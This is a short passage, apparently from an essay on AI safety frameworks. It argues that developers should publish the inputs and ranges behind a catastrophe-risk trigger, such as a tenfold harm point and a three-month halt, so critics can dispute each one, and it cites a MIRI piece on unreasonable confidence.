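A developer can more easily avoid false precision by publishing the inputs and a range along with the trigger. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* challenges companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to publish numbers for that belief so that others can criticise them. Publishing the trigger calculation would partly meet that challenge. Critics could dispute the tenfold point of harm or the three-month halt separately, and the developer could not raise the trigger without saying which input had changed.
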